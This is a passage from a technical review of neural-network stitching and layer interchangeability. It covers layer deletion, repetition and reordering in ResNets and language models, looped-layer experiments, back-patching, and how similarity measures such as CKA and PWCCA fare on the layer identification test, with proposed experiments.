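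Training the connector on labels did not reliably find an exploit in these models either. When DINOv2's second layer fed SigLIP2 on a set of satellite images, a connector trained on labels from a random start reached 25.1% accuracy. Direct matching followed by a linear classifier reached 49.4%, and matching the final activations reached 51.4%. The paper attributes the failure to optimisation, because the training signal has to pass back through more than twenty frozen layers to reach the connector. For this pair, a linear connector reached only 26.1%, against 51.7% for the nonlinear one, even when both began by matching the final activations and then trained on labels. Results from affine connectors in small ResNets may not carry over to models of this size in either direction.

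### Experiments that would settle the point

The missing experiment would vary how abnormal the connector's output is while keeping the two layers fixed. Affine connectors make this easy. Let $T_d$ be the direct-matching connector for a backward stitch, fitted on the whole training set, and $T_t$ the label-trained connector that started from it. Every mixture

$$T_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,T_d + \alpha\,T_t, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

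is also an affine connector. The experimenter would measure relative accuracy and the detector's AUROC as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, with the same rule for batch statistics throughout. If some mixture has high accuracy and an AUROC near 0.5, the stitch does not need abnormal activations. If accuracy and AUROC rise together, exploitation becomes more likely, though label training might also have corrected important errors while adding harmless ones. Running the same measurements on connectors from functional latent alignment would help to distinguish these cases.

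Balogh and Jelasity's detectors could provide a second test, because each is first trained to classify one layer's normal activations. After that stage, an experimenter could use a detector to classify the connector's outputs. If the connector represents the class in the receiver's usual format, the detector should also predict the right label. If only the receiver predicts it, the connector has probably learned something specific to the receiver's weights.

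Neither test would detect a normal activation that corresponds to the wrong image. To check for this, the experimenter could compare each connector output with the expected activations of all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images in the same class, and count how often the correct image is the closest. A connector that transmits only the class would match the correct image about once in 1,000 attempts. The comparison is most useful for backward stitches from the middle of the network, where the sender has probably not yet discarded the differences between images of the same class.

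## Whether layers at different depths do interchangeable work

When a network stitched with a trained connector scores well, it is unclear how much of the work the connector did. Other experiments avoid this problem by using no connector. They delete, repeat or reorder the layers of a frozen network and measure how its answers change. Most of the recent experiments use language models, which also extends the research beyond small image classifiers.

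### Self-stitching with no connector

In a network with skip connections, the activation is a running state that every block reads and adds to: $h_k = h_{k-1} + f_k(h_{k-1})$, where $h_k$ is the activation after block $k$. Where the state keeps its shape, which means throughout a transformer but only within a stage of a ResNet, an experimenter can stitch a network to itself by passing the state along unchanged. Sending the state after block $i$ back to position $j$ makes blocks $j+1$ to $i$ run a second time. Block $j+1$ normally receives $h_j$, but it now receives

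$$h_i = h_j + \sum_{k=j+1}^{i} f_k(h_{k-1}),$$

which differs from the expected activation by the sum of the updates in between. Repeating blocks is thus backward self-stitching without a connector, and deleting them, which leaves their updates out, is forward self-stitching without one.

If the blocks of a stage all refine one estimate, as Greff and colleagues argue, repeating them should do little harm. If they add different things, repeating them adds those things again and the state overshoots.

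A toy case shows why these experiments need careful reading. The state is two numbers. Block A always adds 1 to the first, and block B always adds 1 to the second.

| Blocks run | Total added to the starting state | Distance from the normal result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B (normal) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| B, A (swapped) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| A (B deleted) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A, A (B replaced by a copy of A) | (2, 0) | 1.41 |
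| A, B, A, B (both repeated) | (2, 2) | 1.41 |

Swapping the blocks changes nothing, although they do entirely different work. An affine connector could also make the backward stitch perfect by subtracting (1, 1) from the state before the second run. Its output would equal the expected activation, so direct matching would also give a perfect score. Two blocks can therefore have different functions even if reordering them does no harm or a backward stitch succeeds. Replacing one block with a copy of the other is a more direct test, and here it does more damage than deleting the block.

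### Deleting and shuffling blocks in image networks

Veit and colleagues ran the first well-known experiments of this kind, on a ResNet with 110 layers in 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. After training, they deleted one block at a time and left its skip connection in place. Accuracy barely changed, except for a modest drop when the deleted block was one that shrinks the feature map. They also trained a 15-layer VGG with 128 channels throughout, so that they could remove any layer without a mismatch in shape. Deleting any single layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. A 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet gave similar results to the CIFAR-10 ResNet, though deleting the blocks that shrink the feature map hurt accuracy more.

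Deleting more blocks at random raised the error smoothly. It was still only around 20% after ten of the 54 blocks were gone, compared with 90% for guessing. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

In the shuffling experiment, Veit and colleagues swapped only blocks of compatible shape and left the downsampling blocks in place, so every block stayed in its own stage. The result fits Greff and colleagues' claim about refinement within a stage, but it is not evidence that a block from the last stage could replace one from the first.

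Deleting one block is also a forward self-stitch. These stitches succeeded without a connector, although the relative-depth rule places them outside the triangle of successful pairs, probably because the step was small. One block is about 2% of a 54-block network but an eighth of a ResNet-18, where it may be half of a stage. The sharp edge that Hernandez and colleagues saw may therefore come partly from using short networks, and in a long network the scores probably fall gradually above the diagonal.

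### Which layers of a language model can move

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer language model and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. These edits typically left 72–95% of the models' top predictions unchanged over a million tokens of text. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting the first layer or swapping it with the second severely damaged every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers did the same in a Pythia model but not in a GPT-2 model. Lad et al. suggest that the first layer is in effect part of the input encoding, so that without it every later layer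 receives unfamiliar activations.

They propose that a language model works in four overlapping stages, rather than concluding that the middle layers are alike. The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build up features of the text. From about halfway, layers turn those features into predictions of the next token, and the last layers sharpen the prediction. Their evidence, which they describe as tentative, is that attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in the early layers, and that the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction in the first half of a model. Swapping neighbouring layers moves each by only one position, so a model can tolerate the swap even if layers ten positions apart belong to different stages.

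Larger rearrangements come from Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. They left the outer layers alone and changed how the middle ones ran, affecting more and more layers at a time. Their variants, from the least harmful to the most, came out as follows:

| What happened to the middle layers | Result |
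|---|---|
| Ran in random order | Gradual decline |
| Ran in reverse order | Gradual decline, somewhat worse |
| All ran on the same input, with their outputs averaged | Gradual decline, but a steep fall on mathematics problems |
| Skipped | Gradual decline, worse than any reordering |
| Replaced by copies of the centre layer | Rapid fall to the level of guessing |

Running the middle layers in reverse order worked better than skipping them, so a layer still contributes something useful when its input comes from a layer that doesn't normally precede it. This is good evidence that the middle layers use a common format. Replacing them with copies of the centre layer worked worse than skipping them (last row of the table), which is evidence that they do different things with their inputs. Sun and colleagues drew both conclusions.

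However, the copying experiment ran the centre layer many times in a row, and measurements showed the state drifting out of its usual range. Some of the damage may therefore have come from repeating one layer's update too many times, which would happen even if the other layers did something similar. Replacing a single layer would have better separated this effect from differences between the layers.

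Under most of the rearrangements, scores fell fastest on mathematics and abstract reasoning and more slowly on common-sense sentence completion. In one example, the version with parallel layers set up a shopping sum correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. Some of the middle layers evidently depend on results from earlier ones.

The findings on skipping carried over to the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. How far layers can move therefore depends partly on the model.

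### A stitching matrix with nothing in the connector's place

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) came closest to a full stitching matrix without connectors in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They took Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers, and tested the effect of repeating and of skipping every run of consecutive layers. Each repetition is a backward self-stitch and each skip is a forward one, so they fill the off-diagonal cells of the matrix. The score was accuracy on multiple-choice questions from six subjects of the benchmark MMLU-Pro.

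The results do not fit the triangle pattern. Accuracy collapsed whenever the model repeated or skipped a block of consecutive layers that included layers from both sides of layer 6. Past layer 25, skipping layers had little effect on accuracy, although forward stitching should fail under the triangle rule. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy. The boundaries at layers 6 and 25 also appeared when the researchers compared the next-token predictions decoded from each layer.

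In this model, the region of the network matters more than the direction of the stitch. In the image classifiers, backward stitching may succeed across regions because a trained connector translates one region's format into another's. The comparison is loose because the networks and tasks differ, and Westerhoff and colleagues call their map a correlational result from a single model and benchmark.

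### Whether a repeated layer does more useful work

Researchers have recently tried to improve language models by running some layers twice, which directly tests the refinement account. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) suppose that depth mainly sets how many refining steps a model applies to a shared state, so extra steps should help.

Simply repeating layers did not improve accuracy. When every possible run of layers in Gemma 2 2B was looped three times, each looped version did worse than the normal model on WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which the model must work out what a word refers to. Some scored close to chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, that plain repetition usually lowers accuracy, and Sun and colleagues had seen no gain from repeating layers of Llama2-7B two or three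 times.

Repetition did better when the researchers limited how far it moved the state. Lys and colleagues averaged the looped state with the normal one. Chen and colleagues divided each update by the number of passes. Writing $g(x)$ for the state that the repeated layers produce from $x$, their rule for $K$ passes is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\big(g(x_k) - x_k\big).$$

With $K = 2$, the layers run twice and each run's update is halved, so the total update stays about the same size as in the normal model.

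| Study | Model and test | Layers repeated | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, WinoGrande | 4, near the middle | 68.75% | 69.53% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, average of 16 tasks | 4 of 28, in the middle | 55.54% | 56.09% |
| Chen and colleagues | Same | 6 of 28, in the middle | 55.54% | 54.72% |
| Chen and colleagues | Same | All 28 | 55.54% | 27.81% |

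The gains are small. On WinoGrande, the 0.78-point improvement is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 1.3 points, and Lys and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose which layers to repeat. Their control is more informative. Random noise of the same size as the looping signal gave 68.51%, slightly below the normal model, so the repeated layers at least did not act like noise.

Chen and colleagues explain their rule by treating each layer as one coarse step along a smooth path, which several smaller steps would follow more accurately. Their own toy network counts against this reading, because it worked best with the single full step it had learned during training. Two half-size passes raised its error from 0.015 to 0.36, though this was much less than the 2.88 that two full-size passes produced.

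Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested such gains more strictly in *There Is No Free Loop*. In Qwen3-8B, they ran nine of the 36 layers, in the middle of the model, a second time. This added about a quarter more computation without reducing accuracy, but it gave almost no benefit. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems moved from 89.4% to 91.4%, and on a harder set from 76.0% to 76.6%, and neither change was statistically significant. They also trained models with a loop and compared them with identical models trained without one. The loop improved a model with 0.8 billion parameters by about four points but did not help the models with 4 and 9 billion.

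In most of these studies, repeating layers worked best in the middle of the network. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), four-layer blocks from the middle were the strongest candidates for looping. An informal post by the developer dnhkng (2026), *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, reports gains from repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B and none from repeating a single layer. But in *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (2025), Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar often saw a marked improvement from duplicating the initial self-attention layers once or twice.

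The results are consistent with a weak version of the refinement account, in which neighbouring middle layers make small additions in a common format. The strong version, in which layers simply keep improving a shared estimate, fits poorly, because plain repetition of layers should then have helped or at least done no harm.

### Back-patching in two-step questions

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, fed late activations into early layers to study how models answer questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which require working out that the performer is John Lennon and then recalling his wife. They found that models usually resolve the first step in their early layers and the second in later ones. They suspected that some questions fail because the first step finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the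 second.

To test this, they recorded one token's activation at a later layer, then ran the same question again with that activation, unchanged, in place of the token's activation at an earlier layer. The rest of the model ran as usual. They did this separately for the last token of the first step ("Imagine") and the last token of the question. Unlike backward stitching, back-patching has no connector and replaces only one token's activation.

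Each of six models was tested on 202 to 595 questions that it had got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. Back-patching corrected 32% of these errors in LLaMA 2 13B, the lowest rate, and 66% in Pythia 6.9B, the highest.

Those rates rest on a weak criterion. Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if at least one pair of source and target layers produced the right answer, and they picked the pair for each question after seeing the result. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the source layer is later than the target. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. Real attempts are not independent, so luck would repair fewer questions than that. The method also kept 100% of the questions that a model had already answered correctly, which is unsurprising when a single harmless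 pair is enough.

Luck is unlikely to explain all the successes, because the successful layer pairs were not spread evenly. For the last token of the question in LLaMA 2 13B, most repairs came from moving an activation from the upper layers to the lower ones. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical method, since only some patches work and there is no rule for choosing them in advance.

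Searches over whole orderings of layers have the same problem. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) describes a search that skips, repeats and rearranges layers separately for each question. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) points out that earlier such searches used the correct answers as guidance and that their results transfer narrowly. Westerhoff and colleagues found that when a new ordering fixes a wrong answer, undoing one change usually brings the error back. If layers were generally interchangeable, these fixes should not depend on such exact choices.

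Back-patching, which moves a late layer's activation into an earlier layer, supports the idea that the layers share a format, but not that they do the same work. The early layer can sometimes use the late activation without any translation. However, the proposed explanation for why this corrects some wrong answers is that early layers hold facts that late layers lack, in which case back-patching helps because the layers differ.

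### Stitching without residual connections

Both Lad and colleagues and Sun and colleagues suspect that skip connections make these rearrangements possible. Sun and colleagues proposed repeating their experiments on models without skip connections, but did not do so. In a related test on image classifiers, described in a May 2025 preprint, Athanasiadis and colleagues removed the skip connections from a ResNet-18, which turned it into a plain convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. It reached 94.21% accuracy, making it about as accurate as two ordinary ResNet-18s, which reached 94.51% and 94.03%.

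They then repeated their cross-layer stitching on it. Backward stitching still worked better than forward stitching in every architecture they tried, including under functional latent alignment.

In a plain network, each layer replaces the activation instead of adding to a running state, so nothing encourages distant layers to use the same format. If the asymmetry appears in plain networks too, shared state cannot fully explain it. Athanasiadis and colleagues do not compare how well the most distant pairs do with and without skip connections, so skip connections may still raise the scores.

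This seems to conflict with the VGG whose accuracy fell to chance when Veit and colleagues deleted one layer. The difference is probably the connector. Without one, a plain network's next layer receives channels in an unfamiliar arrangement, so the network fails even if the channels contain all the necessary information. An affine connector can rearrange them. On this reading, skip connections explain why layers can move without a connector, but not why connectors work better from deep to shallow. One-way compatibility is the natural candidate for that, though the connector could also be exploiting the receiver. Neither explanation requires a shared state.

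### Experiments that would separate format from function

Comparing two networks of the same size, one with skip connections and one without, would show how much the running state contributes. An experimenter would compute each network's self-stitching matrix three times, with no connector, with an affine connector fitted by direct matching, and with an affine connector trained on labels. All the layers would need the same shape, as in the custom ResNet-18 that Balogh and Jelasity built. If the triangle appears without a connector only in the residual network, shared state produces it. If it appears in both networks with the directly matched connector, translation is enough to produce it. If it appears only with the connector trained on labels, exploitation is the more likely cause.

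None of these matrices would show whether two layers have the same function. For that, the experimenter should replace a single layer $b$ with a copy of another layer $a$ and compare the result with skipping $b$. Let $R_{\text{full}}$, $R_{\text{skip}}$ and $R_{a \to b}$ be the accuracies of the intact network, the network without $b$, and the network with $a$ in its place. The share of $b$'s contribution that $a$ can supply is

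$$s = \frac{R_{a \to b} - R_{\text{skip}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{skip}}}.$$

If the intact network scores 80%, skipping $b$ gives 74%, and replacing $b$ with a copy of $a$ gives 75%, then $s$ is about 0.17, and $a$ does little of $b$'s work. A negative value means the copy gives lower accuracy than skipping $b$, as in the toy example. The measure is useful only where skipping $b$ noticeably lowers accuracy. This rules out many single middle layers, so short blocks of layers would be a better unit.

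A low score could still mean that $a$ computes the right thing in the wrong channels. The experimenter could allow for this by adding a small affine map before and after the copied layer. Repeating the test with an untrained layer in place of $a$ would then measure how much the maps achieve by themselves.

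## Whether any measure finds the corresponding layer

If label-trained stitching is unreliable, evidence for corresponding layers has to come from another measure. Balogh and Jelasity compared six measures on the networks they had stitched. On ResNet-18, two of the measures nearly always matched a layer to the one in the same position of another network, but on ViT-Ti none did so even half the time.

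### The layer identification test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed the test as a sanity check for similarity measures. Its result is the percentage of layers whose highest-scoring match is the expected layer. Between two separately trained networks, the expected layer is the one in the same position. In Balogh and Jelasity's version, which uses a single network, it is the layer itself.

Kornblith and colleagues designed the test alongside their own measure, CKA. Let each row of a matrix $A$ hold one layer's activation for one image, and let $B$ do the same for another layer and the same images, with the average subtracted from every column. The linear version of CKA is

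$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|B^{\top}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula is easier to understand in terms of pairs of images. For each layer, make a table of the dot products between the activations for every two images. A large positive entry means that the layer responds to those two images in a similar way. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors, so it runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (proportional tables). Rotating a layer's activations or rescaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the score.

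In the XOR example, CKA between the shallow layer, which holds the input, and a deep layer that holds only the class is exactly 0. If the deep layer also keeps the input, CKA rises to 0.94. A label-trained backward stitch, by contrast, reaches 100% accuracy in both cases.

Two of the other measures also compare activations directly. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, whose values correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then averages those correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of one layer's activations. Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance left after rotating one layer's activations as close as possible to the other's.

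Direct matching gives two more measures. The structural score is the distance that remains between the connector's output and the expected activation, and the functional score is the stitched network's relative accuracy. The sixth measure is the relative accuracy after task-loss matching.

In the original test, Kornblith and colleagues compared ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each had nine layers to match, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. Linear CKA matched 99.3% of the layers correctly, linear regression 45.4% and PWCCA 11.1%.

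They also proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map generally gives the same score to all layers that output at least as many numbers per image as there are images. This helps explain such failures, because the first block of a ResNet-18 outputs 65,536 numbers per image and CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images. An unrestricted affine connector would have a similar problem, since it could fit almost any target exactly. Sharing one small map across all grid positions avoids this.

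### Results on ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti

Balogh and Jelasity ran both versions of the test on their CIFAR-10 networks. The chance levels in the first row depend on the number of blocks, which is eight for a ResNet-18 and twelve for a ViT-Ti.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
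| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| Direct matching, structural | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Direct matching, functional | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |

Most of the perfect scores within a network were guaranteed, because CKA, Procrustes distance, PWCCA and structural direct matching all give a layer the best possible score with itself (1 for CKA and 0 for Procrustes distance). Only the two stitching accuracies could have failed, because a stitched network can be more accurate than the original. Of these, only task-loss matching failed.

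Between networks, PWCCA found the corresponding layer in one case out of eight and one out of twelve, the same scores a measure would get by picking the same layer every time. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports a related weakness in canonical correlation analysis, the method that PWCCA refines. Noise from the random starting weights hides differences even between layers that are far apart.

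CKA's score of 96.11% corresponds to 14 errors in 360 cases. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* reports no errors for CKA on ResNet-18, but it averages the similarity scores over several networks before looking for the best match, which can hide errors in individual pairs.

### How much of the failure comes from ties

The 35.28% for task-loss matching looks poor, but it is about what the triangle of successful stitches would produce. Suppose that every pair of blocks in the triangle stitched equally well and that small random differences decided which scored highest. Block $i$ of the sender would then have $i$ equally good partners, and the right one would come out on top $1/i$ of the time. Averaged over eight blocks, the expected score is

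$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{8}\right) \approx 34\%.$$

Chance could plausibly produce differences of this kind. If there are 200 test images on which exactly one of two stitched networks is right, their scores would typically differ by about 14 images, or 0.14 percentage points, by chance alone.

Balogh and Jelasity do not report how close the highest scores were, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, it means the ResNet result could occur even if no distant layer were truly a better match than the counterpart. The transformer result is harder to explain this way, because the same calculation gives 26% for twelve blocks, well above the measured 10%.

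### Why the transformer is harder

On ViT-Ti, CKA did about four times as well as guessing but was still wrong in almost two-thirds of cases. Balogh and Jelasity take the poor scores as further support for earlier findings on vision transformers. Structural direct matching, which nearly equalled CKA on ResNet-18, fell to 25.19% on ViT-Ti. These results weaken the case for replacing task-loss matching with another measure, since none of the alternatives reliably identified the corresponding layer either.

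Not all transformers fail the test. Kornblith and colleagues also ran it on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers, and every measure did much better than guessing. When they took the activations after the skip connection, as with the blocks of ViT-Ti, PWCCA identified 87.0% of the sublayers and linear CKA 73.6%. A variant of CKA that replaces the dot product with a score that decreases with distance reached 98.1% at its best setting.

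Balogh and Jelasity used only linear CKA, because Kornblith and colleagues had found that the two versions usually gave similar results. The two versions gave different results on these encoders, so the choice of version may account for part of the low score on ViT-Ti. The training task may matter too. A translation encoder has to preserve something about every word in the sentence, while a ten-way classifier can discard most of the image, which may make its later layers harder to tell apart. The translation encoders also alternate between two kinds of sublayer, which makes neighbouring sublayers easier to distinguish.

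The test also treats all wrong answers alike, so choosing block 6 instead of block 5 counts the same as choosing block 12. On twelve blocks, a measure that chose at random among the correct block and its immediate neighbors would score 36%. CKA's 34.81% could therefore come from near misses, which would suggest that ViT-Ti layers do correspond, but only approximately. It could equally come from a mixture of correct answers and large errors. Balogh and Jelasity do not report the size of the errors.

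### Tests that use accuracy instead of position

Besides judging measures by layer position, Balogh and Jelasity used two tests from *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, which check whether a measure follows differences in what a layer can do. They measured what a layer can do by its probing accuracy, which is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations.

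The sensitivity test gradually removes directions of variation from one layer's activations until only one is left. This generally lowers probing accuracy, and a good measure should show a growing difference from the original activations. The specificity test compares all the layers of copies of a network trained from different random initializations. A good measure should give large differences between layers whose probing accuracies differ and small differences between layers that differ only in their random initialization.

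Both tests use the activation with the highest probing accuracy as the reference. The score is the rank correlation between the measure's distances from that reference and the gaps in probing accuracy, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations across six combinations of network (ResNet-18 or ViT-Ti) and dataset (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, or the house-number photographs of SVHN). A zero marks a correlation that was not statistically significant.

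| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, functional | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Direct matching, structural | 0.75 to 0.91 | 0 to 0.98 |
| CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0 to 0.99 |

Functional direct matching was the most consistent, and Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching partly for this reason. They did not run either test on task-loss matching, so the table does not show how much better direct matching is than the method they criticise.

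The specificity scores also do not show that direct matching finds corresponding layers. On ViT-Ti networks trained on CIFAR-10, the functional version of direct matching had a specificity of 0.92 but identified only 11.85% of the corresponding layers. Both results are possible because probing accuracy tends to rise with depth, so a measure can correctly rank block 4 as further than block 9 from the best layer even if it cannot distinguish block 4 of one network from block 5 of another.

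### The circularity objection

The test between networks assumes that layers in the same position are the most similar, which is the claim in dispute. If one network did in block 3 what another did in block 4, an accurate measure would fail the test. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) say the experimenter imposes the right answer by design, and point out that such a test is only as valid as the assumption behind it.

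The objection is stronger against a failing score than against a passing one. CKA doesn't use a layer's position, yet its highest score fell on the matching position in 346 of 360 cases. That would be very unlikely if the layers had no correspondence. Grid size and number of channels alone can't explain the result. Each stage of a ResNet-18 has two blocks of the same shape, so a measure that distinguished only between stages would score 50%.

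CKA's success is therefore evidence that small ResNets have corresponding layers, in the sense that those layers place images in similar positions relative to one another. This does not show that one layer could replace its counterpart, or that no other layer could.

Balogh and Jelasity can also reply that the single-network version of their test doesn't need to assume which layers correspond, because a layer is identical to itself. This avoids the circularity, but the single-network test can only rule measures out, and passing it doesn't show that a measure works between networks. PWCCA passed it perfectly and then did no better than chance at matching layers between networks.

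### Judging a one-way measure by its highest score

Athanasiadis and colleagues dispute even the test within a single network. They treat stitching as a one-way measure. Many layers can replace the same one, so the highest score need not identify that layer.

Their remedy is to average the scores for the two directions before looking for the highest. The similarity of blocks 8 and 1, for example, is the average of the scores for stitching 8 into 1 and 1 into 8. In self-stitching, this correctly matched each layer to itself. Averaging also appeared to identify corresponding layers better for every training method they tried, on a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-18 without skip connections. Direct matching improved least, because it was already less one-sided.

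Kornblith and colleagues also averaged the two directions in 2019 for the one-way measures they compared, PWCCA and linear regression. Both still found the corresponding layer much less often than CKA did, so averaging isn't enough for every measure.

A little algebra shows when averaging works. Let $S_{ij}$ be the relative accuracy when layer $i$ feeds layer $j$ of the same network. Layer $i$ is its own best match if, for every other layer $j$,

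$$S_{ii} > \frac{S_{ij} + S_{ji}}{2}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad S_{ii} - S_{ji} > S_{ij} - S_{ii}.$$

If $i$ is the deeper layer, the second inequality holds when the accuracy lost by stitching forward (the left side) exceeds any accuracy gained by stitching backward (the right side).

| Pair of layers | Layer with itself | Backward | Forward | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
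| Far apart | 1.000 | 1.004 | 0.600 | 0.802 | 0.600 |
| Neighbours in a deep network | 1.000 | 1.004 | 0.998 | 1.001 | 0.998 |

In these made-up numbers, averaging corrects the error for the distant pair but not for the neighbours, because skipping one layer of a deep network reduces performance so little. Taking the lower of the two scores, as Almudévar and Ortega do, gives the right answer in both rows because a gain in one direction cannot make up for a loss in the other.

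Neither rule can identify the corresponding layer reliably where forward stitching barely reduces performance. Layer-deletion experiments suggest that this is common in long residual networks and in the middle of language models. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested averaging only on convolutional networks with at most 34 layers, so its value for transformers is unknown. They also acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for functional similarity, so recovering the expected diagonal cannot by itself validate a method.

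### Counterparts, bands and shared order

The claim that two networks have "corresponding layers" can take three forms. The strongest is that each layer in one network has a single best match in the other. A weaker form is that each layer matches a band of neighbouring layers about equally well. The weakest is that the best match never gets shallower as you go deeper in the first network.

The layer identification test checks only for exact counterparts. Its results support exact counterparts in small convolutional networks, at least as measured by CKA, but not in ViT-Ti.

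Bands of similar layers appear in networks with too many layers for their task. Kornblith and colleagues trained a 66-layer convolutional network without skip connections, which was less accurate than an 18-layer version (91.3% against 94.8%). More than half of its layers were very similar to the last one by CKA. Linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving before the halfway point, which confirms that the later layers added little. Looking for the exact counterpart of one of those later layers would be pointless. A 62-layer ResNet showed a milder form of this pattern, with higher CKA between layers in the same stage than between layers in different stages.

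Of the three claims, only a shared order carries over easily to networks of different depths. An 18-layer network cannot match a 34-layer one layer for layer. When Kornblith and colleagues compared shallower and deeper networks, their CKA results suggested that the extra layers fit between the existing ones, which preserves the order.

Klabunde and colleagues test order directly, but only inside one network. Their layer monotonicity test assumes that layers become less similar as more layers separate them. If $m$ is the measure and layers $i \le j < k \le l$ have activations $R_i$, $R_j$, $R_k$ and $R_l$, the outer pair should be no more similar than the inner pair:

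$$m(R_i, R_l) \le m(R_j, R_k).$$

They also report the correlation between a measure's scores and the distance between layers, where 1 is a perfect result. The table gives their example results for a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and for a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Measure | BERT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 0.11 |
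| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Linear regression | 0.90 | 0.55 |

PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly but barely ordered the ResNet's, so a measure that works on one architecture may fail on another. The benchmark does not include stitching, although linear regression is closely related to structural direct matching. Its test of order also rests on an assumption, but a weaker one than that each layer has an exact counterpart. A stitching score that was equally high for every backward pair would satisfy the inequality in that direction, because the inequality allows ties.

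### Tests that would avoid the circularity

The easiest improvement would be to publish more of what the experiments already measured. For each wrong match, researchers could report how many layers separate the chosen layer from the expected one and how much higher the chosen layer scored. Errors of one layer with tiny margins would suggest that bands of neighboring layers correspond, while large errors with clear margins would count against any shared order. Reporting the scores for both directions of each stitch, with their average and minimum, would show whether the failures on ViT-Ti remain under these two-way scores.

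Running the test on untrained networks would show how much of a measure's success comes from the architecture, because two randomly initialised ResNet-18s have layers in corresponding positions but have learned nothing. If CKA identified their layers as well as it does in trained networks, its 96.11% result would be weak evidence about what training produces.

Removing the circularity requires knowing which layers match without relying on their position. One way is to train two networks to compute the same function at different depths, such as sorting CIFAR-100 images into their 20 broader groups. A linear classifier on block 3 would predict the group in one network, while in the other the same kind of classifier would work on block 5 but on no earlier block. Both networks would also learn the 100 classes as usual.

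A measure that tracks what layers do should match block 3 of the first network to block 5 of the second. If it matches block 3 to block 3, it is tracking position or architecture instead. Repeating the experiment with the planted blocks in the same position would show whether the measure can detect the planted function at all.

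## Published claims that rest on matching layers by depth

Many published claims rest on pairing layers by depth without testing other pairings. Researchers have used these pairings to argue that separately trained networks are alike and that brain regions line up with network layers, and to decide where to join two networks. The mismatched-depth results weaken claims that depend on the paired layers corresponding more than claims that only require the joined network to work.

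### Interchangeable networks

Bansal and colleagues asked whether all successful networks learn roughly the same internal features, which they called the "Anna Karenina" scenario, or incompatible ones. To test this, they defined stitching connectivity. Let $A$ and $B$ be networks of the same architecture with $L$ layers, and let $S_i$ be the stitched network that takes its first $i$ layers from $B$ and the rest from $A$, so $S_0$ is $A$ and $S_L$ is $B$. The two networks are stitching-connected if every $S_i$ has a test loss close to $A$'s. Bansal and colleagues conjectured that almost any two networks with the same architecture are stitching-connected if they were trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of data.

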